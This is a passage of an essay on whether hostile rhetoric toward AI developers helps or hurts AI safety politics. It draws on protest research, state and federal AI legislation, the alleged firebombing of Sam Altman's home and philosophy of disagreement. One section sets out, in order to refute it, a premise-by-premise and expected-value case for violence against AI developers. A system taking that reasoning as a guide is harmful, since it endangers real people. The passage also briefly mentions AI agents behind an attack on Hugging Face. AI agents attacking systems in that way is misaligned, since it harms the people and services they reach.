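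In November 2022 the British campaign group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, commissioned surveys of 1,415 people shortly before and after the disruption. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

That rise alone is weak evidence, because the COP27 climate summit was in the news during the same fortnight. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth, which is better evidence, but people who followed the protest closely may also have followed the summit closely. Social Change Lab doubts that this explains the result, because greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to greater support for climate policies. If anything, it was linked to slightly less support, though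 the link was too weak to rule out chance. There was also a hint of polarisation, with people already unsympathetic to the cause becoming slightly less supportive of climate policy and sympathisers slightly more.

So the moderates may have gained supporters without the policy gaining any. For a campaign that wants a law, the second is what counts.

Extreme protest more clearly hurts the groups that use it. In six experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The Activist's Dilemma* found that it made people identify less with the movement, in causes ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. This is compatible with the radical flank experiments, which Feinberg and Willer also worked on, because a group can make itself unpopular while a more moderate group benefits. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further studies,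 of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive protest alienated people from the activists but not from the wider climate movement.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examined three years of the group's protests. Just Stop Oil got far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but most of it was hostile. The *Daily Mail* used "eco-zealots" in 32% of its articles that mentioned the group. In a survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted, which was an end to new oil and gas licences. 16% of the public viewed it favourably.

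The coverage helped put licences on the agenda. Articles about them rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in articles about the group. That summer, public opinion moved against a ban, though it later moved back. Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security. The Labour government that followed banned new licences, a policy it had announced before taking office. The Conservatives also cited the protests to justify harsher laws against protesters. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the group was neither effective nor counterproductive in changing opinion on climate policy.

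Readers' politics matter too. For *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. For about a month after heavy coverage of a radical climate group, comments about the moderate group Fridays for Future became more favourable on left-leaning sites and less favourable on right-leaning ones. Over longer periods the benefit disappeared, and on left-leaning sites it reversed. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports more encouraging preliminary results from Britain, based on showing people real articles about protests.

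All of this research concerns what protesters do, and calling someone a murderer is much milder than throwing stones at a car. I expect insults to produce less contrast with moderates and less backlash, but nobody seems to have measured either. AI safety is also a smaller and less familiar movement than environmentalism. Social Change Lab suspects that radicals help most when the public can easily tell the factions apart. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says AI safety has mostly worked behind the scenes, so many voters may know nothing about its moderates.

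### California's two attempts

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

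Opponents campaigned bitterly against the bill. Some venture capitalists and start-up investors claimed that it could send developers to prison. They based this on a provision that made lying to the state punishable as perjury. Legislators removed that provision in August. Many opponents also portrayed the bill as the work of a fringe movement obsessed with science fiction, which is close to what Critch and Krueger had feared.

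Yet both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, so the hostility didn't stop the legislature. It could have influenced Newsom, but so could lobbying by Google, Meta and OpenAI, opposition from Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress, and the importance of technology companies to the state's economy. Newsom said he objected to the bill's design, but a governor who wanted to please the industry might well have given the same reason, so we can't tell from the veto which of these mattered.

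A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by the same senator. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and special liability. Between the two decisions, a group of experts Newsom had appointed published a report that recommended more transparency.

The insults had not stopped, but the proposal had become weaker, Anthropic supported it, and Newsom had his experts' report. This suggests that the bill's content and backers mattered more than the tone of the argument. Hostility may still have done harm, because the 2024 fight may have delayed a law by a year and stripped out its strongest parts. The fight may also have helped, because legislators may have learned from it what the industry would accept.

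### The Senate votes 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties had objected to it, along with child-safety groups, musicians and Steve Bannon.

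Hostile language was useful here. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the ban, warned that it could let big technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Both parties disliked those companies, and this shared dislike held together a coalition that agreed on little else. This is roughly how Miller intended his theory to work, although the target was the technology industry in general and the complaint had little to do with extinction.

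The vote makes the agreement look stronger than it was, though. It took place during an all-night session, after a compromise between Blackburn and Ted Cruz had collapsed. By then the ban was certain to fail, so senators who had wanted it, including Cruz, voted to drop it. States also had a strong reason to protect their own powers, whatever they thought of AI companies.

Market research a year later suggests a similar coalition. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that recorded members' reactions to different messages. The argument for safeguards that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the attack on Hugging Face, and only then to possible catastrophes. Focus groups are small and Engagious is a commercial firm, so this is only weak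 evidence about what persuades people.

Trump's actions in late 2025 partly tested Lee's theory. In November he publicly demanded a single federal standard in place of state laws, and his allies tried to put one into the annual defence bill. They failed, although his party controlled both chambers. In December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Congressional leaders never held a separate vote on the proposal, so there is no count of how the parties would have divided.

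### New York and Illinois

About a week after Trump's order, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. She had negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. Her decision to sign fits Lee's theory well, since a Democratic governor loses little by defying a Republican president and may gain from it. But the New York legislature had passed the bill in June, before Trump took up the issue publicly, so his position can't have caused that vote.

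In August 2025 the governor of Illinois signed a law aimed at a narrower danger. It bars companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000. Legislators could support it without any opinion about superintelligence, and few people had a reason to call its sponsors cultists or communists. In cases like this, it is at least as likely that the debate stayed calm because the law was easy to pass as that the calm helped it pass.

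This problem affects every comparison between the states. Hostility tends to be greatest where somebody stands to lose the most from a proposal, so a bill that fails after a vicious argument might have failed even if the argument had been polite.

### Everything changed at once in the summer of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, safety advocates no longer struggled to get meetings with politicians. Zvi relays Nate Soares's account of arranging to see one member of Congress in September and ending up answering questions from about six. The uncompromising argument in Soares and Yudkowsky's book had persuaded Representative Greg Casar of the danger. The pollster David Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues he asked about, roughly level with crime.

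The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, so it alone probably can't explain such a sudden rise in the autumn. Coxon's resignation and the argument that followed probably contributed. But his posts included an insider's testimony, a frightening prediction and an accusation of recklessness, any of which could have attracted attention, and nobody can tell how many people would have read them without the accusation. Amodei's call for pacing, the press coverage and the lobbying by both sides also came within a few days of the posts.

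Legislators' own discussions are a better clue. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI, the senators already knew the details of the Hugging Face attack, according to an observer whose account Zvi reproduces. They all seemed to want new legislation and stricter liability for developers, and one asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI to improve itself. They disagreed about China, but they discussed what the agents had done rather than who was a murderer or a cultist. The observer was sympathetic to safety advocates, and senators who attend such a hearing are probably more worried than their colleagues. Still, the account suggests that the incidents gave legislators something to agree on that years of warnings hadn't.

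A Federal Trade Commission investigation into the hacking incidents was also uncontroversial. Zvi found nobody at the AI labs or among safety advocates who objected, and at least one prominent technology optimist welcomed it.

Trump's posts of 14 September, with their talk of hoaxes and traitors, pushed the other way. The leaders of the two parties in the House divided as Lee would predict, with the Democrat Hakeem Jeffries calling for "decisive action" and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, warning against hasty rules. But The New York Times dates Johnson's warning to the Sunday before Trump's posts, so the posts can't have caused it. Senate Republicans were less united, since Thune, their leader, was working with Democrats on a bill and Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI. Senators risk little by holding hearings or making statements, so only a recorded vote on a bill that Trump opposes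 would show how many Republicans are willing to defy him.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump signed it two weeks after warning "traitors" to beware, and the companies' leaders had asked for a slowdown, so insults evidently don't prevent a deal when both sides want one.

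They may have affected what kind of deal it was. Trump had called the danger a hoax, which made it easier for him to sign a voluntary accord than a law that treated the danger as real. But he had opposed most AI regulation since returning to office, so he would probably have preferred a voluntary accord anyway.

### Super PACs and the elections of November 2026

Much of the pressure on legislators came from money rather than public argument. The industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors such as Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

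One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him over the work his former employer, Palantir, did for immigration authorities, not over AI. The cryptocurrency industry had done something similar in 2024, when its super PAC spent about $10 million opposing Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, with advertisements that didn't mention cryptocurrency.

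This makes sense if the intended audience is other politicians. Voters who rank AI 22nd won't reject a candidate over it, but a legislator who sees a colleague targeted by many hostile advertisements may decide not to sponsor an AI bill. This hostility has little to do with the labels used in the AI debate, and it doesn't show up in opinion polls about AI.

Both sides had reasons to claim victory in the elections of 3 November, but a super PAC's record of wins is poor evidence of its influence. These groups often support candidates who are likely to win anyway, because they want the gratitude of people who will hold office. In the close races, voters were also choosing on prices, immigration and their opinion of Trump. A more informative test would take legislators who held similar views on AI before the campaign and compare how those who faced heavy spending and those who didn't vote on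 the next AI bill.

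## Does calling opponents murderers lead to violence?

Calling someone a murderer might persuade a listener to attack them. This worry became more urgent in April 2026, when a man allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The writings attributed to the suspect show a fear of extinction, but the published passages don't call Altman a murderer. Research has found that violent language mainly affects people who are already aggressive.

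### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, was a 20-year-old community college student from Texas. In a federal complaint written three days after the attack, an FBI agent alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April he threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a gate (Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*). At about 5 a.m., she alleges, he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested him at the headquarters and found incendiary devices, kerosene and a three-part document.

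In the first part, titled "Your Last Warning", he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. He listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill", he had to lead by example. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

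Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes incendiary devices. California brought eight charges, including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He pleaded not guilty on 5 May.

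Prosecutors and defence lawyers disagree about how to characterise the attack on Sam Altman's home. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* covers the bail hearing. The prosecutor said the suspect had spent weeks planning to get a gun, drive from Texas and find Altman. The defence said he had no criminal record, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had suffered from psychosis. One of his lawyers had earlier called the attack "a property crime, at best" (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*). The judge accepted that the suspect might be seriously ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

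In June police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him (Maxwell (2026), *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). Nobody has shown that she did. On 8 July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of a trial. His lawyer was not seeking it at that stage, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. In late October Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reported that he had pleaded not guilty to the federal explosives charges as well. All the allegations above remain unproven.

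Moreno-Gama had little known contact with organised safety advocates. About two years before the attack, he joined PauseAI's public Discord server (a group chat), where he posted 34 messages. PauseAI said he had no other involvement. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) also quotes an essay from his Substack newsletter, in which he blames "a few insecure men at the top" for the race to build AI and praises a warrior who is willing to kill for his ideas.

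### Other attacks and threats

Two days after the firebombing, the *San Francisco Standard* reported what appeared to be a second attack on Altman's home. Police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had nothing to do with Altman and that there was no sign anyone had targeted his home.

Four days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre in his district, which residents opposed over pollution and its use of water and electricity. Police had made no arrest by late October, according to Exame. If the note reflects the motive, this attack had little to do with fear of extinction from AI.

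According to Exame, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, studied both attacks. They thought opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism, but they found no link between the attackers and no coordinated campaign. Most opposition was peaceful. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) similarly found that explicit, credible threats made up only a fraction of online posts against data centres.

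AI company staff have still had reason to be afraid. On 15 April a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that he needed to warn someone and that a senior executive was "going to be killed". He left without violence and was not arrested. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) also describes a man who allegedly threatened to mutilate Anthropic employees' children.

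Critics of AI companies have received threats too. The week of the firebombing, Gary Marcus wrote that an investor, whom he didn't name, had called for violence against him. People who blame one side's language for violence often forget that the other side uses similar language. Andreessen, for example, had called preventable deaths "a form of murder" two and a half years before the firebombing.

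### Who got the blame?

Hours after the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping to discourage another attack. He asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and accepted that people's fear of AI was justified. He also mentioned an "incendiary article" about him and wrote that "words have power". The *New Yorker* had just published a long investigation into whether people could trust him. When an editor at the newsletter Transformer pointed out that he seemed to be blaming journalism for the attack, Altman said he regretted his choice of words (Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home*).

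He was right to withdraw it. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews, and a powerful person can't reasonably ask critics to stop reporting facts because a reader might turn violent. Asking them to tone down insults is much easier to accept.

Other people blamed safety advocates. Their strongest argument is that warnings of extinction give listeners an unusually strong reason to act. If respected experts say that a few companies will probably kill your family, firebombing an executive may look like self-defence, and in a large enough audience somebody unstable will eventually see it that way. Critics could also cite Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time*, in which he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That is an argument for force, although he was describing how governments might enforce a treaty, which is very different from an individual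 throwing a firebomb.

Safety advocates condemned the attack at once. PauseAI said that everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation (Newsmax, *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be immoral even if it worked. He complained that some critics treated people as secret supporters of violence if they called it ineffective without also calling it immoral. In his view, people stress that violence doesn't work because nearly everyone already agrees that it is wrong.

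Zvi also defended saying that AI will probably kill everyone, because he believes it. A rule against such statements would also silence many AI developers. Altman signed a statement in May 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Things other than fear of extinction can also make people desperate. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that the industry contributes to extremism by describing AI as disruptive and inevitable. Someone who hears that AI will take their job and that nobody can prevent it may conclude that lawful protest is pointless.

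Nobody outside the case can say which of these influences, if any, affected Moreno-Gama. As Zvi points out, PauseAI's language might have affected him, or he might have joined the server because he was already afraid. His lawyers offer a third explanation, that psychosis turned an ordinary fear into a plan.

### What research on violent language has found

The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe published the best-known experiments on this subject in 2014. He showed Americans campaign messages that differed only in a few words. In one version the politician promised to "fight" for people's future, and the other version used peaceful language. Kalmoe then measured support for political violence, for example by asking whether "a few well-aimed bullets" could fix some of people's problems with government. The violent wording made little difference on average, but it increased support for violence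 among people with aggressive personalities.

"Fight" is a mild metaphor that politicians use every day. Kalmoe didn't test "murderer," which is an accusation. "Murderer" might have a larger effect than "fight" because it offers a reason for violence, or a smaller one because it shocks people into rejecting the speaker.

Research on moral language is closer to the question. In 2018 Marlon Mooijman and colleagues studied tweets from the 2015 protests in Baltimore after a man died in police custody. Moral language was more common on days with violence, and the number of moral tweets in an hour helped predict later arrests. People may simply moralise more when a protest is getting worse. But in experiments the same team found that people who saw an issue in moral terms were more accepting of violent protest over it, particularly if they believed that others shared their values. In an online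 group where everyone calls AI developers murderers, members would see the issue in moral terms and believe that others shared their values.

Surveys can overstate support for political violence. Earlier surveys had suggested that between 8% and 40% of Americans supported it. In 2022 Sean Westwood and colleagues published four survey experiments with 4,904 participants, in which they described specific violent acts and checked whether participants were paying attention. Their median estimate was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in the earlier work. Some people in the earlier surveys had clicked at random, and others had apparently taken vague questions about "violence" to include much milder acts. Nearly everyone in the new experiments wanted the attacker in the story to face criminal charges.

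Random clicking can also create false links between attitudes. Westwood and colleagues found that it had inflated the relationship between support for violence and other characteristics about fourfold. A 2026 study, quoted in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The link may be real, but inattentive participants could have exaggerated it. The fear also may not cause the support, since some people may be anxious and angry about many things.

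The lower figure is only partly reassuring, because 2.9% of American adults is more than seven million people. Hardly any of them will ever attack anyone, but if a post reached 100 million people, as Coxon's did, and drove one reader in 50 million to violence, there would be two attacks. That effect matters most here, and surveys and experiments with a few thousand people can't detect it.

Making people like each other more might not prevent violence either. In the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, treatments that reduced dislike of the other party were no more likely to reduce support for violence. So the case for avoiding "murderer" is mainly that the word seems to make violence permissible, not that politeness has been shown to prevent attacks.

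### From "they are killing us" to "force is justified"

Calling opponents murderers very rarely leads to killing, but a few killers have used the accusation as their justification. Opponents of abortion have called it murder for decades. In 1994 Paul Hill, a former minister, shot and killed a doctor and his escort outside a clinic in Florida and claimed he was defending unborn children. The judge wouldn't let him present that defence to the jury, and Florida executed him in 2003. Anti-abortion attackers killed 11 people in the United States between 1993 and 2015, while tens of millions of people who considered abortion murder attacked nobody.

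Applied to AI, Hill's reasoning would go like this:

1. AI developers are going to kill people.
2. Anyone may use force against a killer if it would save the victims and nothing milder would.
3. Attacking AI developers would save the victims.
4. Nothing milder would save them.
5. So anyone may attack AI developers.

Most people accept some version of the rule that permits force against a killer, since they would want a bystander to tackle a gunman. Zvi rejects private political violence without exception, so he can reject the argument on that premise alone. People who allow exceptions should also reject the argument, because its other three premises are false or unsupported.

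The claim that developers are going to kill people overstates even Hubinger's estimate, which alarmed many people but put the chance at only a little over 10% within a decade. Under American law, people may generally use force to defend others only against an unlawful attack that is happening or about to happen. Training a model is legal, and any catastrophe could be years away. This requirement also protects people from each other's mistakes, since someone who kills because of a prediction may be wrong and can't undo it. As discussed above, neither developers nor supporters of a pause fit the ordinary meaning of "murderer".

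Uncertainty about the danger isn't enough to rule out violence, because the stakes are so high. A 10% chance of killing 8.2 billion people means 820 million expected deaths. By that arithmetic, killing one person would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in eight billion. People such as Yudkowsky and Soares, who think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence, would not accept that the danger is too uncertain to act on.

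But the arithmetic works only if the attacker knows that violence would lower the risk. Violence could easily raise the risk, for example by making companies more secretive or leading officials to treat every safety advocate as a potential terrorist. A one-in-eight-billion increase is as easy to imagine as a decrease. An attacker who can't tell which is more likely would be causing a certain death with no expected reduction in risk to justify it.

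An accelerationist who believed that a one-year pause would cause 3 million deaths could use the same arithmetic to justify killing the people campaigning for it. If private estimates of future deaths justified violence, both sides would be equally justified in attacking each other, even though at most one side could be right about the numbers.

The claim that violence would save people is weak as well. Thousands of engineers in several companies and countries know how to train frontier models. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, most of the company's staff threatened to move to Microsoft and continue their work there. Yudkowsky argues for an international agreement because he thinks the others would keep building if one company stopped. The political scientist Max Abrahms studied 28 terrorist groups in 2006 and found that they achieved only 7% of their 42 policy aims, though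 some of those aims were so ambitious that peaceful campaigners would probably have failed too. Violence sometimes gets results. After an anti-abortion extremist murdered George Tiller in 2009, his clinic in Wichita, Kansas, closed, and no other opened in the city until 2013. But Tiller was one of very few doctors in the country who performed late abortions, and AI companies don't depend on one person in that way.

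Lawful means were available. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the same month Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that it was time to act. California already had SB 53. By the autumn of 2026, members of Congress were seeking out safety advocates, and Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. None of this guarantees that Congress will act in time, and a safety advocate may reasonably think it won't. But advocates who lose a vote, or have to wait for one, can still take part in the political process. A resident who is certain that a neighbour's driving will kill a child can call the police, warn other parents and campaign for speed bumps, but she may not shoot the neighbour if the council rejects the bumps.

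### What can a worried speaker say?

Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has good reason to say so, and the argument above doesn't require them to hide it. But they have to avoid supplying the missing premises that would make violence seem justified. Saying "They are mass murderers" describes an uncertain danger as a crime already under way, and saying "Nothing can stop them now" suggests that lawful means have failed.

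Zvi says safety advocates should drop several phrases even if they think them accurate, including "murderers", "evil", any form of "what did you expect" after an attack, and the claim that the companies brought it on themselves. The table gives some alternatives, including one for accelerationists.

| What the speaker might say | What keeps the claim without the accusation |
|---|---|
| "They are mass murderers" | "I think there is a 10% chance that what they are building kills everyone, and they have no right to take that risk" |
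| "Nothing can stop them now" | "Congress could stop them, and here is the bill I want it to pass" |
| "They brought this attack on themselves" | "The attack was wrong, and I still want a pause" |
| "Slowing AI down is murder" | "A one-year pause could mean 3 million deaths that AI would have prevented" |

The alternatives in the right-hand column still let a speaker call a risk unjustifiable, name the company responsible and demand that the government shut a project down. They also include claims that opponents can check, such as the 10% or the 3 million.

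Campaigners can avoid calling AI developers evil without misleading anyone about the size of the danger or what they want done. Some will think this gives up too much, because moral words probably help posts spread and Geoffrey Miller's plan to stigmatise the industry depends on calling its work evil. A speaker who sincerely believes that developers are evil might also feel dishonest leaving that out, but nobody has to voice every judgement they hold. Zvi mentions that the writer Andy Masley, who compared this debate to the one over abortion, urges particular caution when describing individuals. Individuals are easier to attack than an industry because an angry reader can look up an executive's address.

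Careful wording won't prevent every attack. A person in acute psychosis may find a command to kill in a calm policy paper. PauseAI argues that peaceful campaigns reduce the danger, because without them frightened people might act alone. The argument serves PauseAI's interests, but it may be true, since an isolated person has nobody to notice when he starts talking about violence. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* advises analysts to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement towards action, rather than opposition to AI alone. Fellow campaigners are often the first to see such signs. In November 2025 the protest group Stop AI expelled a member who had assaulted a colleague and renounced non-violence, and told the police he might be a danger to AI company employees.

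## Can people argue with opponents they believe to be wicked or dishonest?

A campaigner can stop calling AI developers murderers and still believe they are wicked or dishonest. An accelerationist can believe the same of the campaigner. Philosophers and political theorists disagree about whether two such people can argue, largely because they disagree about what argument requires. Some think the two must share many beliefs, while others think they only need to keep talking.

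### Arguing without common ground

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, the philosopher Robert Fogelin (1985) imagines two people running errands. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other wants to go to the grocery store last so that the ice cream doesn't melt. They can argue about the order because both know the roads and neither wants rotten fish or melted ice cream, although nobody says so. People also need a shared way to settle disputes. Two baseball fans can look up who hit more triples last year, but there is no point in arguing if one of them rejects the record book.

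A deep disagreement is a clash between these background commitments, whether it is calm or heated. It shows when the two sides still disagree after correcting each other's ordinary mistakes and accepting the same facts. Fogelin's main examples are abortion and racial quotas. People can agree on when a fetus's heartbeat begins and still disagree about whether the fetus has the moral status of a person. He thinks the conditions for argument don't exist in such cases, and people can only try to persuade each other by other means.

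Fogelin also points out that calling someone pig-headed means accusing him of clinging to a view despite reasons he would accept in any other context. Someone who alleges bias likewise has to show which facts the other person suppressed. Both charges appeal to common ground. Calling someone a liar does so even more clearly, because it implies that he privately agrees with the accuser. A safety advocate who says that an executive is lying about the danger is therefore denying that the two of them have a deep disagreement.

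Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, replies that Fogelin has the order wrong, because people usually reach common ground by arguing, as each side finds weaknesses in its own view and strengths in the other. He also points out that people do argue about abortion and quotas, some of them very well. Lugg accepts that nobody can settle the dispute over quotas yet, so he and Fogelin disagree less than they seem to. Wright separates two claims in Fogelin's paper, a modest one that argument can't resolve some disputes and a radical one that no rational method can resolve them. Lugg's reply is more effective against the radical claim.

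Fogelin's test suggests that the dispute over a pause is mostly not deep. Suppose both sides agreed that a one-year pause would lead to 3 million deaths but lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, saving 82 million lives on average. Most accelerationists would presumably support the pause. If both sides agreed that a pause would not make anyone safer, most safety advocates would drop the idea. Some disagreements would remain, such as whether it would be bad for AI systems to replace humanity. The more common difficulty is that nobody can look up the chance of extinction in a record book. This makes the dispute hard to settle, but people can still find errors in each other's reasoning.

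### Reasons an opponent could accept

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes public reason as the requirement that rules be justifiable to everyone they claim authority over. The best-known version is by Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*. He argues that when officials use political power, they should offer reasons they think other people could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. It isn't enough for others to understand the reasons, since Michael Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him for heresy.

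Rawls calls this the duty of civility, though it has little to do with politeness. He insists that it is a moral duty and must not be a legal one, because a legal duty would violate freedom of speech. It applies to judges, officials and candidates when they discuss fundamental questions, and other citizens fulfil it by holding those people to it. It doesn't apply to newspapers, churches or private associations. The duty would therefore cover Trump's posts about traitors if they concern a fundamental question, but not Andreessen's manifesto.

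Critics complain that the duty makes people leave out what matters most to them. The philosopher Michael Sandel, whose argument appears in First Things' *Tyranny of Public Reason*, says the duty would keep people who believe a fetus is a child from trying to convince anyone of it in a legislature. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Public Reason and Precluded Reasons*, compares the duty to an oath to tell "the partial truth".

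Rawls answers that people may bring in their religious or philosophical beliefs at any time, as long as they eventually add public reasons. For example, a senator could say that building superintelligence usurps God's role if she later explained how a ban would protect people's lives. This answers much of the complaint but not all of it, because someone who has only a religious reason still has to give way. Rawls also admits that he can't say exactly who must give the public reasons, or when.

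He thinks people may argue from an opponent's values, as in the experiments on moral reframing, as long as they say openly that they don't hold those values themselves. A secular campaigner could tell religious senators, "I'm not a believer, but I think your beliefs support this bill." This admission makes the argument harder to call a trick.

Most of the argument about a pause already meets Rawls's standard, because nearly everyone can accept deaths as a reason for or against doing something. But Rawls offers little help to someone whose opponents are wicked or dishonest. The citizens he describes accept fair terms only if others do too, and he declines to engage with people who see politics as a relation of friend or foe.

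In *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 4*, Thompson and Gutmann say that people who defend a policy on moral grounds should choose the justification that rejects as little as possible of the opposing view. They call this an economy of moral disagreement, and one side can practise it alone. In the dispute over speed bumps, a resident could say that cars pass the school too fast, or that cars have ruined civilisation. Both are reasons for a bump, but drivers can accept the first without giving up anything else they believe. Similarly, a supporter of a pause can object to a 10% risk of extinction without objecting to technological progress, and an accelerationist can object to a halt in training without objecting to safety tests.

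Thompson and Gutmann agree with critics that there is a real risk that moral argument will turn ordinary disputes into battles of principle and make compromise harder. The experiments on surveillance and hiring algorithms found the same effect. But Thompson and Gutmann reply that leaving morality out leads to compromises nobody can justify. Talking about justice adds nothing to a dispute that is only about the cost of health care, but leaving justice out won't settle a dispute about excluding immigrants from it. They ask people to recognise the moral merit in an opponent's claim only to the extent that it has any.

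### Adversaries and enemies

Fogelin and the political theorist Chantal Mouffe both quote Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that when two irreconcilable principles meet, each person declares the other "a fool and heretic". Fogelin thinks argument fails at that point, while Mouffe thinks democratic politics has to deal with this situation.

She takes part of her view from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Schmitt thought that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. An enemy, for him, is someone a group may have to fight and kill, but need not be morally evil. He also thought that liberals refuse to face this conflict and treat politics as a matter of ethics and economics instead.

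In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, Mouffe agrees with Schmitt that politics always divides people into "us" and "them", but rejects his conclusion that liberal democracy is doomed. She thinks a democracy can turn enemies into adversaries, people whose ideas we fight but whose right to defend them we don't question. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality, though they interpret both differently and may never agree. Compromises between them are temporary, and changing sides is more like converting to a religion than losing an argument.

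This implies fairly clearly that people can argue with opponents they believe to be wicked. An adversary doesn't have to be good, just as Schmitt's enemy doesn't have to be evil. A safety advocate can think an AI executive is greedy and reckless and still treat him as an adversary, by letting him speak and accepting the result if Congress votes his way. Calling him a traitor is harder to reconcile with treating him as an adversary, because treason is a crime and people don't usually debate with someone they think belongs in prison.

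But somebody has to decide who counts as an adversary. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe says that people who reject the basis of pluralist democracy are still enemies. She criticises Rawls for excluding people he considers unreasonable, and this looks like much the same exclusion. She replies that every democracy has to draw such a line and should admit that the choice is political instead of claiming that reason requires it. Her position is more candid, but it gives an excluded person less to appeal to, because someone Rawls calls unreasonable can at least try to show that Rawls is mistaken.

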